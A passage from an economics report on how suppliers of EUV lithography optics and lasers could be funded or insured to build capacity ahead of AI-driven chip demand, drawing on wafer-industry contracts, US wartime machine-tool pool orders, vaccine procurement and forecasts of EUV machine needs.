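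Even with cooperative customers, the expansion lost money at first. Sumco's operating profit fell by 13.4 billion yen in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, while its depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on its plant, rose by 13.5 billion yen as new factories came into use. In the second quarter of 2026 it shipped a record number of 300-millimetre wafers but still made an operating loss of 1.1 billion yen, according to Quartr's *Sumco (3436) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). It was earning cash, but not enough to cover the depreciation.

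The contracts were also short compared with the time needed to build the factories they supported. Sumco signed five-year contracts in 2021 and was still finishing its new factories in the summer of 2025, when the original terms had only about a year left. If Zeiss needs four years to open a hall, a five-year commitment that starts on signing would cover only one year of production, so the commitment would have to start when the hall opens.

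### Deposits in a long slump

Siltronic, a German wafer maker, invested €2.4 billion in 2022 and 2023, while building a large factory in Singapore. By 2025 its sales were a quarter lower than in 2022, and an operating profit of €496 million had become a loss of €26 million, according to Siltronic's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It slowed the factory's start-up because demand was lower than expected. The company reported falling prices outside its long-term contracts, so the contracts seem to have given it some protection.

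Siltronic still held €482.5 million of customers' prepayments at the end of March 2026, €24 million less than three months before (Siltronic, 2026). Its net debt at the end of 2025 was €837 million. Without these prepayments, it would have had to borrow around €500 million more while it was losing money. They have worked like a cheap loan, because Siltronic still owes customers the wafers and will receive less cash when it delivers them.

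GlobalWafers held NT$23.5 billion of prepayments in early 2026, more than in the middle of the 2021 shortage, according to Quartr's *GlobalWafers (6488) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). The figure shows that the company held a lot of its customers' money through the weak years, but it may include deposits under newer contracts, so it isn't evidence that every customer from 2021 stayed.

Chipmakers mostly kept their contracts, while solar companies tried to get out of theirs. One reason is that wafer prices fell much less than polysilicon prices. Wafer shipments grew 5.8 percent in 2025 while revenue fell 1.2 percent (SEMI, 2026), so the average price per unit of area fell by about 7 percent, and a customer that broke its contract would have saved little. Large chipmakers could also afford to pay, and they will need the same few wafer makers in the next shortage. SolarWorld was competing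 with companies that bought polysilicon at a far lower price, so it might have failed even if it had kept its contract.

### Reservations and financing in the AI boom

The AI boom has brought similar arrangements back. In July 2026, GlobalWafers and the American memory-chip maker Micron announced a "mutual intent" to work together under a long-term agreement, with Micron providing $500 million to support GlobalWafers' American operations, according to Focus Taiwan's *GlobalWafers, Micron reach consensus on long-term partnership deal* (2026). The announcement does not yet commit Micron to buy wafers, but under the plan Micron would help fund a supplier's capacity when wafer makers have had several poor years and have little reason to add capacity based only on a forecast.

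Nvidia has made purchase commitments to Lumentum and Coherent, which make lasers and other optical parts for data centres, and has also invested in both companies. Money paid for new shares is safer for a supplier than a prepayment, because the supplier never has to repay it in cash or goods. In exchange, the buyer gets a share of the supplier's future profits. Trumpf's owners, who want to stay independent, would probably refuse such an offer.

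Makers of large gas turbines have been more cautious. An American boom in gas-fired power stations ended abruptly in the early 2000s and left them with too much capacity. When data centres pushed up demand for electricity in 2025 and 2026, they charged customers to reserve production slots and expanded slowly. These fees discourage customers from joining several queues at once, much as ASML's down payments do. They do less to pay for a new factory, because the customer is reserving output from a plant that the maker already has or has decided to build. If a customer drops out, the maker can resell the slot only if other customers are still waiting.

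These newer arrangements show what suppliers can ask for in a boom, but none has been through a downturn, so it is not yet clear what suppliers will end up with.

### When buyers fail together

Hemlock had contracts with SolarWorld and Kyocera, but both customers sold solar panels, and both asked for lower prices when the solar market slumped. Having several customers protects a supplier if one of them is badly run, but does little to protect it from a slump in the market they all serve.

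This makes promises worth less than they seem. In the earlier plant example, the supplier would build at once if the buyers guaranteed to pay it 57 in a bust. Suppose buyers keep such promises 80 percent of the time and default only in busts. If the chance of a bust is 40 percent, they default in half of all busts, so the supplier would need a promise of 114, which is more than the whole plant costs. If defaults were equally likely in booms and busts, a promise of 71 would be enough, since 80 percent of 71 is 57.

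A deposit avoids this. Suppose the buyers pay it when construction starts, and the supplier keeps it in a bust but deducts it from their bills a year later in a boom. A deposit of about 46 would make building now as good for the supplier as waiting. It would cost the buyers about 21 on average, the same as a guarantee of 57 that they always honour, because in a boom they get the deposit back and lose only a year's interest. But the buyers have to find the cash at the start and trust the supplier to build.

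By this standard, the deposits in these industries were probably too small to remove the suppliers' risk. The payments Wacker kept and the damages it received in 2014 came to 7 percent of its investment. Siltronic's prepayments at the end of 2025 equalled about a fifth of what it had invested in 2022 and 2023. The suppliers built anyway, perhaps because they feared losing the market to each other, or because they believed in the boom as firmly as their customers.

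### How close the cases come to Zeiss and Trumpf

| | Polysilicon | Silicon wafers | EUV optics and lasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival suppliers | Many, some of them subsidised | A few large ones, and growing Chinese firms | None at present |
| Can the buyer save by switching in a slump? | Yes, a lot | Somewhat | No |
| Can the supplier sell to someone else? | Yes, at the market price | Yes, to other chipmakers | No |
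| Buyer's ability to pay | Weak in the bust | Mostly strong | Strong at ASML |

ASML would be a much safer customer than SolarWorld. Its cash at the end of 2025 would pay for almost three years of purchases from Zeiss SMT and its sister companies, and ASML couldn't escape a contract by buying cheaper mirrors elsewhere. Zeiss would therefore have less to fear from default than from the kind of request to renegotiate that Sumco faced. Zeiss would find it hard to refuse a request to delay deliveries, because it couldn't sell the optics to anyone else in the meantime, whereas Hemlock could sue a customer and go on selling to others.

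The cases are a poor guide to how often such contracts work. Hemlock's terms are public because it went to court, and its unopened plant made the news because it was one of the largest projects in Tennessee. Little public record remains of contracts that both sides honored, or of plants that nobody built because buyers wouldn't commit. The cases do show how these contracts can fail to protect a supplier. Hemlock and Wacker sold the same product in the same bust, and their experience clearly favors cash paid in advance over promises to buy later.

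Deposits for lithography needn't be large. In the plant example, the deposit was 46 percent of the cost. The same share of a building project like the €70 million one Trumpf planned in 2015 would be about €32 million, roughly a fifth of the price of one EUV machine. The specialised equipment inside would need a separate deposit, probably a larger one.

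## Case histories: government support for capacity ahead of demand

When early capacity is worth more to society than to its buyers, or when the buyers can't agree on who should pay, a government may have to fund it. The United States did so for machine tools during the Second World War and the Korean War, and for vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic. Each time, it committed money before anyone knew who, if anyone, would use the output.

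### Four ways to pay

| Instrument | What it takes off the supplier | What the supplier still risks |
|---|---|---|
| Grant or cheap loan | Part of the cost of building | Most of the loss on an idle plant |
| Government-owned plant, leased to the supplier | The investment in the plant | The cost of hiring and training staff |
| Guaranteed purchase | Unsold output | Weak demand after the guarantee ends |
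| Insurance against idle capacity | Part of the loss in a slump | The rest of that loss, and finding the money to build |

In the earlier plant example, building now was as good as waiting if the supplier received either a one-time grant of 20.7 or a guarantee that paid 57 in a bust, which cost the same on average. The government could instead build the plant itself for 100 and charge the supplier rent of 10.5 a year in a boom and 4 in a bust. The supplier would then do slightly better than by waiting, and the government would lose about 21 on average, almost the same as with the grant or guarantee. A grant has to be larger if it stays on offer, but the lease and the guarantee can stay on offer because they help mainly in a bust.

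American law already provides for most of these instruments. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* lists loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and government equipment installed in private factories, but not payments for idle plant.

### Pool orders in the Second World War

Machine tools, such as lathes and grinders, cut and shape the metal parts of other machines. Demand for them swings, as it does for lithography machines, because customers buy most of them when they expand. *Time* reported that in early 1940 the toolmaker Niles-Bement-Pond had a backlog of $8.7 million, up 400 percent in a year, and was telling customers to wait their turn. But toolmakers were reluctant to expand because they feared the orders would vanish if the emergency passed, according to *Options and Cost of Improving Industrial Responsiveness* (1985), a study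 by Analytic Sciences Corporation for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency.

In February 1941 the government began placing "pool orders", which the toolmakers' trade association had proposed to the Army in 1939. Military and civilian officials worked out with the industry which tools the war would require. A government company, the Defense Plant Corporation, then ordered them before it knew which factories would use them. It paid 30 percent of the price in advance as working capital. When an arms manufacturer ordered the same tool, its order replaced the pool order and the government got its advance back. If the toolmaker finished a tool that no manufacturer had ordered, the corporation paid the other 70 percent and put the tool in storage.

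Pool orders made up 3 percent of new machine-tool orders at the start of 1941. Their share rose to 58 percent in the first quarter of 1942, just after the United States entered the war, and to 63 percent in the last quarter of that year. The government stopped placing them in mid-1943, but resumed temporarily in December 1944, when the Battle of the Bulge increased the need for ammunition.

The direct losses were tiny. Of the $1.945 billion in the programme, only $23 million worth of tools went into storage, and the government later sold all but $2 million worth, leaving about 0.1 percent of the total without a buyer. Analytic Sciences Corporation describes the $1.945 billion as money advanced, but it was almost certainly the value of the orders. If it had been the 30 percent advances alone, the orders would have totalled about $6.5 billion, more than four times the industry's output in 1942,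 its best year of the war. The Senate Select Committee on Small Business's *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952) puts that year's output at $1.54 billion.

Such small losses don't show that the officials forecast demand well, because the United States entered the war ten months after the first pool orders, and from then on there was a user for almost any tool. If peace had come in 1941, the government might have had to store most of what it had ordered.

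The effect of the orders is also hard to measure. One official historian called them a major factor in a sevenfold rise in machine-tool production by the end of 1942. Analytic Sciences Corporation tried to verify such claims but couldn't, because the government was also offering loans, tax relief and contracts for new plant, and nobody knows how fast production would have grown without the orders. It still judged the programme worthwhile, since even a modest speed-up would have justified a loss of $2 million.

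Pool orders protected toolmakers against losses on finished or half-finished tools, and were meant more to speed up deliveries than to raise total output. A similar order for EUV optics might persuade Zeiss to start making mirrors early in a hall it already has, but it wouldn't protect Zeiss against losses if a new hall stood empty ten years later.

The government often paid for plant directly. The Defense Plant Corporation committed nearly $9 billion to building and equipping factories for companies to run. In the aircraft industry, the government paid almost 90 percent of the cost of expansion and conversion, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, and most of the new capacity was ready within a year of America's entry into the war. Companies had little of their own money in the factories, which removed their main reason to wait.

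Government ownership brought other problems. Jesse Jones, who controlled the corporation's parent agency, insisted on negotiating the largest deals himself. American Affairs argues that this slowed the defence programme before Pearl Harbor and let established companies stifle competition. Zeiss and Trumpf have no competitors to stifle, but a government that owned a plant would have to negotiate with the only firm able to run it, and that firm could hold out for a low rent.

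### The slump that pool orders did not cover

The greater harm came after 1945, when the government had far more machine tools than it needed. It sold 300,000 of them at 15 cents on the dollar and swamped the market, according to Time's *The Key to Rearmament*. The Senate committee puts the price at 20 cents on the dollar, and 5 cents or less for schools. Toolmakers lost much of their normal market for years, and by July 1950 they were shipping about $25 million of tools a month, a fifth of the 1942 rate.

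The government had insured toolmakers against unsold tools and then helped cause the slump they had feared. It had not promised to protect their future sales when it bought the tools, and after the war it had good reason to get rid of them. The committee recommended that the government stockpile surplus tools next time.

Lithography could have a similar problem. If AI spending collapsed, struggling chipmakers might sell EUV machines only a few years old, and each resold machine could replace an order for a new one. If a government had bought optics to keep Zeiss busy during the slump, releasing them later would also take orders from Zeiss in the recovery. Storing them indefinitely would avoid this, but they might become obsolete. Insurance that paid Zeiss for idle plant wouldn't create a surplus, because the plant wouldn't be producing optics.

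### Korea and the lathes nobody wanted

Toolmakers were still weak when the Korean War began in June 1950, and the government didn't have a full programme to help them until the summer of 1951. By early 1952 it had placed pool orders worth more than $1 billion. Monthly shipments rose from $25 million in July 1950 to $48 million a year later and $86 million in January 1952, and the average backlog fell from 23 months of output to 17.

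Output had nearly doubled before the main programme began, so the pool orders can't account for all of the growth. The government then raised the price ceilings for machine tools, gave toolmakers priority for steel and other materials, offered their workers exemptions from the draft and let companies write off new plant quickly for tax. It also bought equipment and rented it to toolmakers that didn't want to risk their own money.

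Money couldn't quickly replace the skilled workers who had left. Warner & Swasey, a lathe maker, had only 600 production workers in June 1950. It hired nearly 1,000 people over the next six months, too many for the existing staff to train, and its efficiency measure fell from 90 to 57. The Bullard Company hired 2,871 people in 14 months and lost 1,473. A government that wants Zeiss to expand quickly after a slump might do better to help it keep its opticians than to pay for another hall.

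The worst failure was an order for 757 large lathes. The Air Force told the government in 1951 that it needed them urgently, and Bullard was to have Fisher Body, a division of General Motors, build them. The order would cost almost $69 million, or about $90,600 per lathe, compared with about $38,000 for those Bullard made itself. In September the under secretary of the Air Force urged officials to conclude the deal regardless of price. Two months later Bullard reported that it couldn't find any contractors who wanted the lathes. The Air Force checked and found that it had cut its aircraft plans and that other machines could do much of the work. The government cancelled the order in February 1952, a few weeks before Fisher was due to deliver the first lathe. It had set aside $10 million for the contract and didn't yet know how much it could recover.

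Some people suspected that Bullard had stalled on purpose to keep Fisher from becoming a competitor. Air Force officials said they had seen no sign of this, and the Air Force's own change of plan is enough to explain the cancellation. It had first wanted 2,400 aircraft engines a month and ended up planning for 800, with the peak two years later. A senior official told the Senate committee that the early schedules had been "completely unrealistic".

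This case is the strongest historical evidence against letting officials decide how much capacity an industry needs. The Air Force controlled its own orders and still misjudged them within months. A European ministry would know much less about how many EUV machines chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States will want in 2031. It would have to rely on ASML's forecasts, and ASML would have less reason to forecast carefully if taxpayers bore the loss.

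### Orders on standby

After the Korean War, the government looked for a cheaper way to prepare. From 1956 it signed standby contracts with toolmakers, which it could activate by telegram in an emergency. It dropped them in 1969 and revived them in 1982. Two years later, 97 toolmakers had agreed to supply nearly 9,000 tools worth $1.2 billion, on terms much like those of the pool orders. If a tool found no buyer, the government would pay 90 percent of the list price and withhold the rest until somebody took the tool, which gave the toolmaker a reason to keep looking for a buyer.

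The emergency agency estimated that these "trigger orders" could save 6 to 21 months. Analytic Sciences Corporation thought that highly unlikely and called the programme "a hollow shell", because the government hadn't worked out which tools it would need. When officials asked the armed services for a list in an exercise, the Air Force's purchasing arm said compiling one would take 9 to 12 months, which could use up most of the time saved.

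A standby contract for EUV optics could settle the price, the advance payment and the compensation for cancellation before a boom. The trigger would need to be simple, such as a set level of chip equipment orders, to avoid spending a year compiling a list. But the contract would save only negotiating time, and if Zeiss had no spare hall, it would still need years to build one after the contract was triggered.

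### Paying for vaccines before approval

Vaccine makers also have to decide when to build capacity. In Chicago Policy Review's *A Better Way to Vaccinate the World*, the economist Michael Kremer explained that large-scale capacity normally has to wait until trials have shown that a vaccine works. In 2020 the American programme Operation Warp Speed paid some companies to expand and start production while trials were still running. The government would lose the money if a vaccine failed, but doses of a successful one would be ready months earlier.

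Its contracts divided the risk in different ways. Pfizer was to receive $2 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators approved the vaccine (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020, *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*). This protected Pfizer against weak demand but left it with the risk of a failed trial. Novavax got a $1.6 billion contract that also covered development and large-scale manufacturing. American regulators did not authorise its vaccine until July 2022, long after other companies had supplied the country. The government had paid for capacity it turned out not to need, which is to be expected when backing several uncertain projects.

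A $628 million agreement with Emergent BioSolutions was closer to a capacity reservation. The government used it to secure space on production lines, mainly at a factory in Baltimore. In 2021 contamination there ruined millions of doses, and the agreement ended that November. A buyer that reserves capacity for a difficult production process can end up with a factory but no usable output. The same risk applies to mirrors for EUV machines, which are at least as difficult to make as vaccines.

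Even with such losses, building capacity early was probably worth the money. In *Science* in 2021, Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues estimated that capacity for another billion vaccine courses a year would bring benefits of $576 to $989 per course, when a course sold for $6 to $40. Manufacturers could earn only a small part of that benefit. In *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021), Ahuja, Athey and colleagues concluded that a buyer in a hurry should fund capacity directly and bear most of the risk of failure, while still rewarding speed.

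The case for government support is weaker for chip capacity. Ending a pandemic a month earlier saves lives and reopens economies, and economists can roughly estimate the value of both. Nobody has a comparable estimate for an additional EUV machine, and part of the machine's value to one AI company may come at the expense of another.

### Why a promise to buy may add no capacity

Kremer and Rachel Glennerster had proposed advance market commitments in 2004 to get vaccines developed for poor countries. Donors put money into a fund, which adds a subsidy to the price of each dose a poor country buys until the money runs out. In 2007 the Gates Foundation and several governments pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that then killed more than 700,000 children under five each year. The vaccines were already nearly finished, so the main aim was to get companies to build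 enough capacity to make as many as 210 million additional doses a year.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder report in *Advance Market Commitments* that the programme led to three vaccines, and that more than 150 million children had received one by 2020, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. It is unclear how many of these children would have got a vaccine without the programme, since the companies also had richer markets to sell to. The three economists helped design the programme, so they aren't neutral judges of it.

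But they are critical of its original design. Their model has one supplier that builds first and bargains over the price later. Without support, it builds the capacity *Q* at which

*P*(*Q*) = *c* + *κ*/*β*

*P*(*Q*) is what one more unit is worth to the buyer when capacity is *Q*, *c* is the cost of producing it, *κ* is the cost of the capacity for it, and *β* is the supplier's share of the gains from trade. The buyer and supplier together do best when *P*(*Q*) = *c* + *κ*. A supplier that pays for all the capacity but gets half the gains (*β* = 1/2) acts as if capacity cost twice as much as it does.

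The earlier example of deliberate scarcity fits this model. The supplier split the value of the optics equally with the buyer and built capacity for 120 sets, although 160 would have been best for the two together. Here is what different funds would do if the buyer paid for them.

| Terms | Sets built | Fund | Supplier's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fund | 120 | 0 | 3,600 | 8,400 |
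| Subsidy per set until the fund runs out | 120 | 800 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 40 for each set of committed supply | 160 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| Fund paid only if the supplier delivers all 160 | 160 | 800 | 3,600 | 9,200 |

A simple fund does not increase capacity, because it is worth the same to the supplier however much capacity it builds. A supplier that builds less draws the money down more slowly, but the rest earns interest and the supplier gets it later. For the pneumococcal vaccine, an expert group that included the three economists therefore recommended a change, and each company's share of the fund came to depend on how much supply it committed to.

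Paying for committed supply raises capacity, but in the example it costs so much that the buyer would be better off with no fund. The buyer pays 40 for all 160 sets, including the 120 that the supplier would have built anyway. A contract that pays nothing unless the supplier reaches the full 160 gets the same capacity for an eighth of the money. But somebody has to know that 160 is the right target and what capacity costs. Even the vaccine experts still had a wide range of estimates for production costs after many interviews with the industry, and critics later said that the programme had overpaid.

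Paying directly for capacity would avoid waiting for deliveries, but Kremer and colleagues warn that a company could take the money and build a poor-quality factory. It could also build a good factory and sell it for another use, though this is unlikely with a factory for EUV optics.

When a government pays in place of the buyer, part of the aid ends up with the buyer. Suppose ASML was the buyer and Germany put the 800 into the fund in the last row. The supplier would still earn 3,600, and ASML would earn 10,000, or 1,600 more than with no fund. The government could halve its cost by paying the supplier 400 towards construction and keeping that payment out of the price talks. This might not be possible at Zeiss, because the formula for the price of its optics depends on how its lithography business performs, and aid could improve those results.

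### What chip policy pays for

European aid to Zeiss has gone mainly to new technology. In 2018 the European Commission allowed France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom to give up to €1.75 billion to a joint microelectronics project, in which Zeiss worked on EUV optics. A second project followed in 2023, with up to €8.1 billion from 14 countries. Under the rules for such projects, governments can support research, development and the first industrial use of a technology, but not mass production. The aid may therefore help Zeiss develop a better mirror, but it can't fund a second hall to make more of its existing mirrors.

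The European Chips Act of 2023 gave governments a way to subsidise factories, and they have used it mostly for chip plants. In August 2024 the European Commission approved €5 billion of German aid for a factory in Dresden led by TSMC. The act favours facilities that are the first of their kind in the European Union. Zeiss would find it hard to present another EUV optics hall as a first, because the only such halls in the world are already in Germany. The Commission began consulting on a revision of the act in 2025. A revised act would do more for the supply of optics if it let governments support additional capacity at a sole supplier, even when the technology isn't new.

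The Dutch government's Beethoven plan of March 2024 put about €2.5 billion into housing, transport, education and the power grid, mostly around Eindhoven. It should help ASML find staff and expand its own site. That may be useful now that ASML is short of space, but it doesn't reduce the risk that a new hall at Oberkochen or Ditzingen would sit idle.

American support could give Trumpf a competitor. In December 2025 the US Department of Commerce signed a non-binding letter of intent to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up that wants to make EUV light with a particle accelerator. If this works, lithography machines could do without Trumpf's laser and the tin droplets. The money is for developing a prototype, so it will not add to the supply of light sources in the next few years. The prospect of a rival might spur Trumpf to expand sooner, but it could also discourage investment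 in laser plant that takes a decade or more to pay off.

These programmes pay for research, infrastructure, new kinds of factory and a possible substitute. An offer to cover part of Zeiss's or Trumpf's loss on idle plant would be new.

### Aid for a hall that Zeiss would build anyway

European governments would need the Commission's approval for such an offer, since EU law restricts aid that distorts competition. A company generally has to apply before it starts work, because aid can't have caused a project that was already under way. The rule protects taxpayers, but it also gives a company that hopes for aid a reason to delay construction. TSMC and its partners announced the Dresden factory a year before the Commission approved the subsidy. If Zeiss postponed a hall for a year while it waited for a decision, the offer of aid would have delayed the capacity it was meant to speed up.

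The Commission also looks for a funding gap, the amount by which a project's expected earnings, discounted to today, fall short of its cost. The plant in the earlier example has no funding gap, yet the supplier would rather wait. A gap appears only if the Commission compares building now with building a year later. An official who looked at the plant alone would wrongly expect the supplier to build now without help.

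Zeiss has kept building since 2022 with interest-free loans from ASML, which has plenty of cash to lend more. A general subsidy for optics plants would therefore pay largely for halls that Zeiss is already building. Insurance would waste less money if it covered only capacity beyond an agreed baseline, such as the plant needed for ASML's announced output, because taxpayers wouldn't be paying for existing plans. But Zeiss and ASML would set those plans themselves, and they would have a reason to announce modest ones to keep the baseline low.

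They would also know more than the insurer about future demand, and would be most eager to insure when they privately expected a slump. The usual remedy is to leave the insured with part of the loss. The guarantee of 57 does this, since a supplier with it would still lose 8 in a bust. Under the Korean War lathe contract, Bullard would likewise get only 82.5 percent of the price of a machine it couldn't sell.

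Deciding when the insurance should pay would be harder. Zeiss could report idle equipment when the real problem was faulty mirrors. ASML's shipments would be no better a test, because they would also fall if Zeiss delivered too little. Worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment would be a safer trigger, because they are largely outside Zeiss's control. But they might not fall when demand for EUV parts did, and insurance tied to them might have paid Trumpf nothing for its EUV slump in 2024/25.

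### Should European taxpayers insure foreign chipmakers' supply?

The sums would be moderate by the standards of chip policy. Zeiss SMT has borrowed nearly €2 billion from ASML for plant. A government that insured that much plant on the terms of the example would pay about €1.1 billion in a bust and lose around €400 million on average. Germany was willing to give the factory in Dresden more than ten times that average loss.

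The largest buyers of EUV machines are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, as are most of the companies that would profit from a faster supply of AI chips. Germany would get jobs, tax revenue and perhaps some influence from a larger Zeiss, but most of the benefit would go abroad. Each government also has a reason to let another pay, because a chipmaker in Arizona gets its machine sooner no matter which government insures Zeiss's hall at Oberkochen.

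Europe could answer this by charging the chipmakers that buy the machines. In the plant example, a levy of 38 on chipmakers, collected a year later and only if the boom lasts, would cover the average cost of the guarantee. Chipmakers would have to pay the levy because Zeiss would go back to waiting if it paid for its own guarantee. A government might collect the levy through ASML, as a surcharge on each machine. Chipmakers would object, but they would pay only in years when they badly needed machines.

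But if chipmakers are willing to pay such a surcharge, ASML could arrange the scheme without a government. It has the cash to back the guarantee, it knows the market better than any ministry, and its customers are asking to order machines for 2030. Public money would then mostly replace private money. Taxpayers have a stronger reason to pay for capacity that the companies would rightly refuse to finance because it has only a small chance of being needed (between 10 and 20 percent in the earlier invented example). Before insuring such capacity, a government would have to be confident that the extra chips were worth much more to the public than to the companies that buy them.

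## Forecasts: could suppliers build fast enough in an AI takeoff?

The case for paying suppliers to hold extra capacity is strongest if demand might grow far faster than companies plan for. The extreme example is an AI takeoff, in which AI speeds up its own development and the wider economy, and demand for chips rises much faster than before. Zeiss took four years from groundbreaking to first move-in at Oberkochen, so its ability to keep up would depend mostly on what it had started building before the takeoff.

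### Machines per gigawatt

The AI industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw. In March 2026 the chip analyst Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how many EUV machines it takes to make the chips for one gigawatt. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers of the most advanced logic, 6,000 wafers of an older kind and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each advanced logic wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. If a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, the number of machines that have to work for a year is

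2,000,000 / (75 × 8,760 × 0.9) = 3.4

Patel rounds this to three and a half. If an AI chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, running a million chips takes 2 gigawatts, and making them takes seven machines one year.

Patel expected ASML to make about 70 EUV machines in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300, so they would have about 700 by then. That would be enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if the machines were used for nothing else. ASML has since raised its production plans. If it makes 122 machines a year from 2028 to 2030, chipmakers will have almost 800 by the end of 2030.

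The least reliable number in the calculation is 75 wafers an hour. ASML's current machines can process up to 220, according to KitGuru's *ASML machines could yield 50% more chips by 2030*. Some gap is normal, because the rating assumes a fixed dose of light and difficult layers need more. But Patel doesn't explain why his gap is so large. At 150 wafers an hour, a gigawatt would take fewer than two machines. For simplicity, he also leaves out future gains in speed.

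The energy research firm Enverus expects far fewer AI chips, with a forecast of 25 gigawatts in 2030 and a range of 18 to 35 (EnergyNow, 2026). It expects AI to use about 30 percent of all EUV passes by then, up from 20 to 25 percent in 2025. By Patel's figures, 30 percent of 700 machines could make 60 gigawatts. The Enverus forecast looks low, since Patel estimates that the United States alone will add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in just one year, 2026, though Enverus and Patel may be counting different things.

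Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, builds on Patel's estimate. It calculates that 700 machines could make 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips in total between 2026 and 2031, or about half that if other products took half the capacity. It projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. Yearly growth would slow from a factor of 2.2 to 1.25, mainly because of EUV.

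The forecasters also disagree about when lithography will become the tightest limit. Patel expects it in 2028 or 2029. Enverus names advanced packaging, the step that joins finished chips together, as the main near-term bottleneck. But Kearl, in an article for the same firm, *Scarcity of the EUV Lithography Machine, Infinite Demand*, calls ASML's deliveries the primary constraint. These claims could both be right if packaging is the tightest limit first and lithography later, since packaging plants are simpler and quicker to build.

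AI has also been able to grow by taking logic chip capacity from other products. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). Patel thinks AI can no longer grow this way, since Nvidia is now TSMC's largest customer. But the largest customer doesn't necessarily use most of the capacity. If AI accounts for a quarter of EUV passes, its use could quadruple before it displaced all other products, though phones and computers would become much more expensive.

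### A plant that takes four years

Suppose demand for optics grows at a steady rate and Zeiss needs four years to open a plant. The second column of the table gives demand on opening day as a multiple of demand at groundbreaking. The third shows how long before the growth begins Zeiss would have to break ground to double its capacity by the time demand has doubled.

| Growth in demand | Demand after four years | Head start needed |
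|---|---|---|
| 30 percent a year | 2.9 times | 1.4 years |
| Doubling every two years | 4 times | 2 years |
| Doubling every year | 16 times | 3 years |

If demand doubles every year, each year Zeiss cuts from construction time halves the capacity it needs on opening day. An empty hall ready for equipment would therefore be very valuable in a takeoff. If the equipment took two years to arrive, Zeiss would need to install four times its original capacity, instead of the sixteen times it would need if the whole project took four years.

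AI computing power already grows this fast, at 2.2 times a year according to Europe 2031. OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to the low double digits in 2027, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* calculates that reaching 12 gigawatts would mean growing 2.5 times a year. Demand for optics has grown much more slowly because AI uses only part of the world's chips and each new generation of chips does more work per wafer.

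When growth speeds up, orders for optics jump by more than the table suggests, because the accelerator that deepens slumps also works in a takeoff. By Patel's count and ASML's plans, chipmakers will have about 340 EUV machines at the end of 2026. Suppose AI uses 85 of them, a quarter, and other products keep the rest. If AI then needs twice as many every year, and machines get no faster, ASML would have to deliver these numbers:

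| Year | Machines AI needs by year end | New machines required | ASML's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 170 | 85 | About 85 |
| 2028 | 340 | 170 | 110 to 122 |
| 2029 | 680 | 340 | None announced |
| 2030 | 1,360 | 680 | None announced |

ASML's plan would keep pace with demand in an AI takeoff for one year. In 2030 Zeiss would have to deliver more than ten times as many sets of optics as in 2026, and a hall begun at the end of 2026 would not yet be open. Chipmakers could delay the shortage by making fewer chips for phones and computers. If they eventually used every EUV machine in the world for AI chips, and ASML made 122 machines a year from 2028, there would be almost enough machines until the end of 2029.

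ASML's new buildings may be ready sooner than new ones at Zeiss. ASML began work on its second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September 2026 and expects to open the first phase in 2029, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). If Zeiss had started another complex that day and built at its previous pace, it would move in about a year or more after ASML's first phase opens. Unless the halls Zeiss is now building at Oberkochen have spare room, ASML could have too few optics to use all its new assembly space.

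### More chips without new halls

Until recently, ASML took about 22 weeks to build and test an EUV machine in its cleanrooms. It wants to cut this to 15 or 16, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. At 65 machines a year and 22 weeks each, ASML has 27 or 28 in progress at once. If the supply of parts kept pace, cutting the build time to 15.5 weeks would let it make about 92 a year in the same space, roughly 40 percent more. To make 110 a year, it would need room to work on about five more machines at once. It could get that room by moving research out of its production cleanrooms, which it already plans to do.

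The remaining gain may be smaller, because ASML had probably made part of the cut by the time it forecast 65 machines for 2026. Some of the time saved comes from less testing. ASML expects to maintain quality, but a fault it misses in Eindhoven could delay a chipmaker by more than the time the shorter test saved.

New machines are also faster. In July 2026 ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that the company planned to ship 30 percent more machines in 2027 than in 2026, and that together they would add about 45 percent more wafer capacity than the 2026 machines, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The average machine shipped in 2027 would therefore be about 12 percent more productive than one shipped in 2026.

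Upgrades could matter more because they apply to machines already in use. Raising the output of all 340 machines by 10 percent would add as much capacity as 34 new ones. Chipmakers are buying upgrades eagerly. These purchases helped lift ASML's sales of service and upgrades to €2.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, €300 million more than the company had expected, according to ASML (2026).

The largest gain would come from a brighter light source. ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, up from 600 watts in current machines, and expects it to allow about 330 wafers an hour by 2031, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). A model rated at 260 wafers an hour will come earlier. Large chipmakers have also agreed to a chipmaking change that could make ASML's newest machines 40 percent more productive, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers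 embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026), but chipmakers still have few of these machines.

Only some of these measures relieve Zeiss and Trumpf.

| Measure | Possible gain | More optics? | More lasers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter build time | About 40 percent more machines | A full set for each | One for each |
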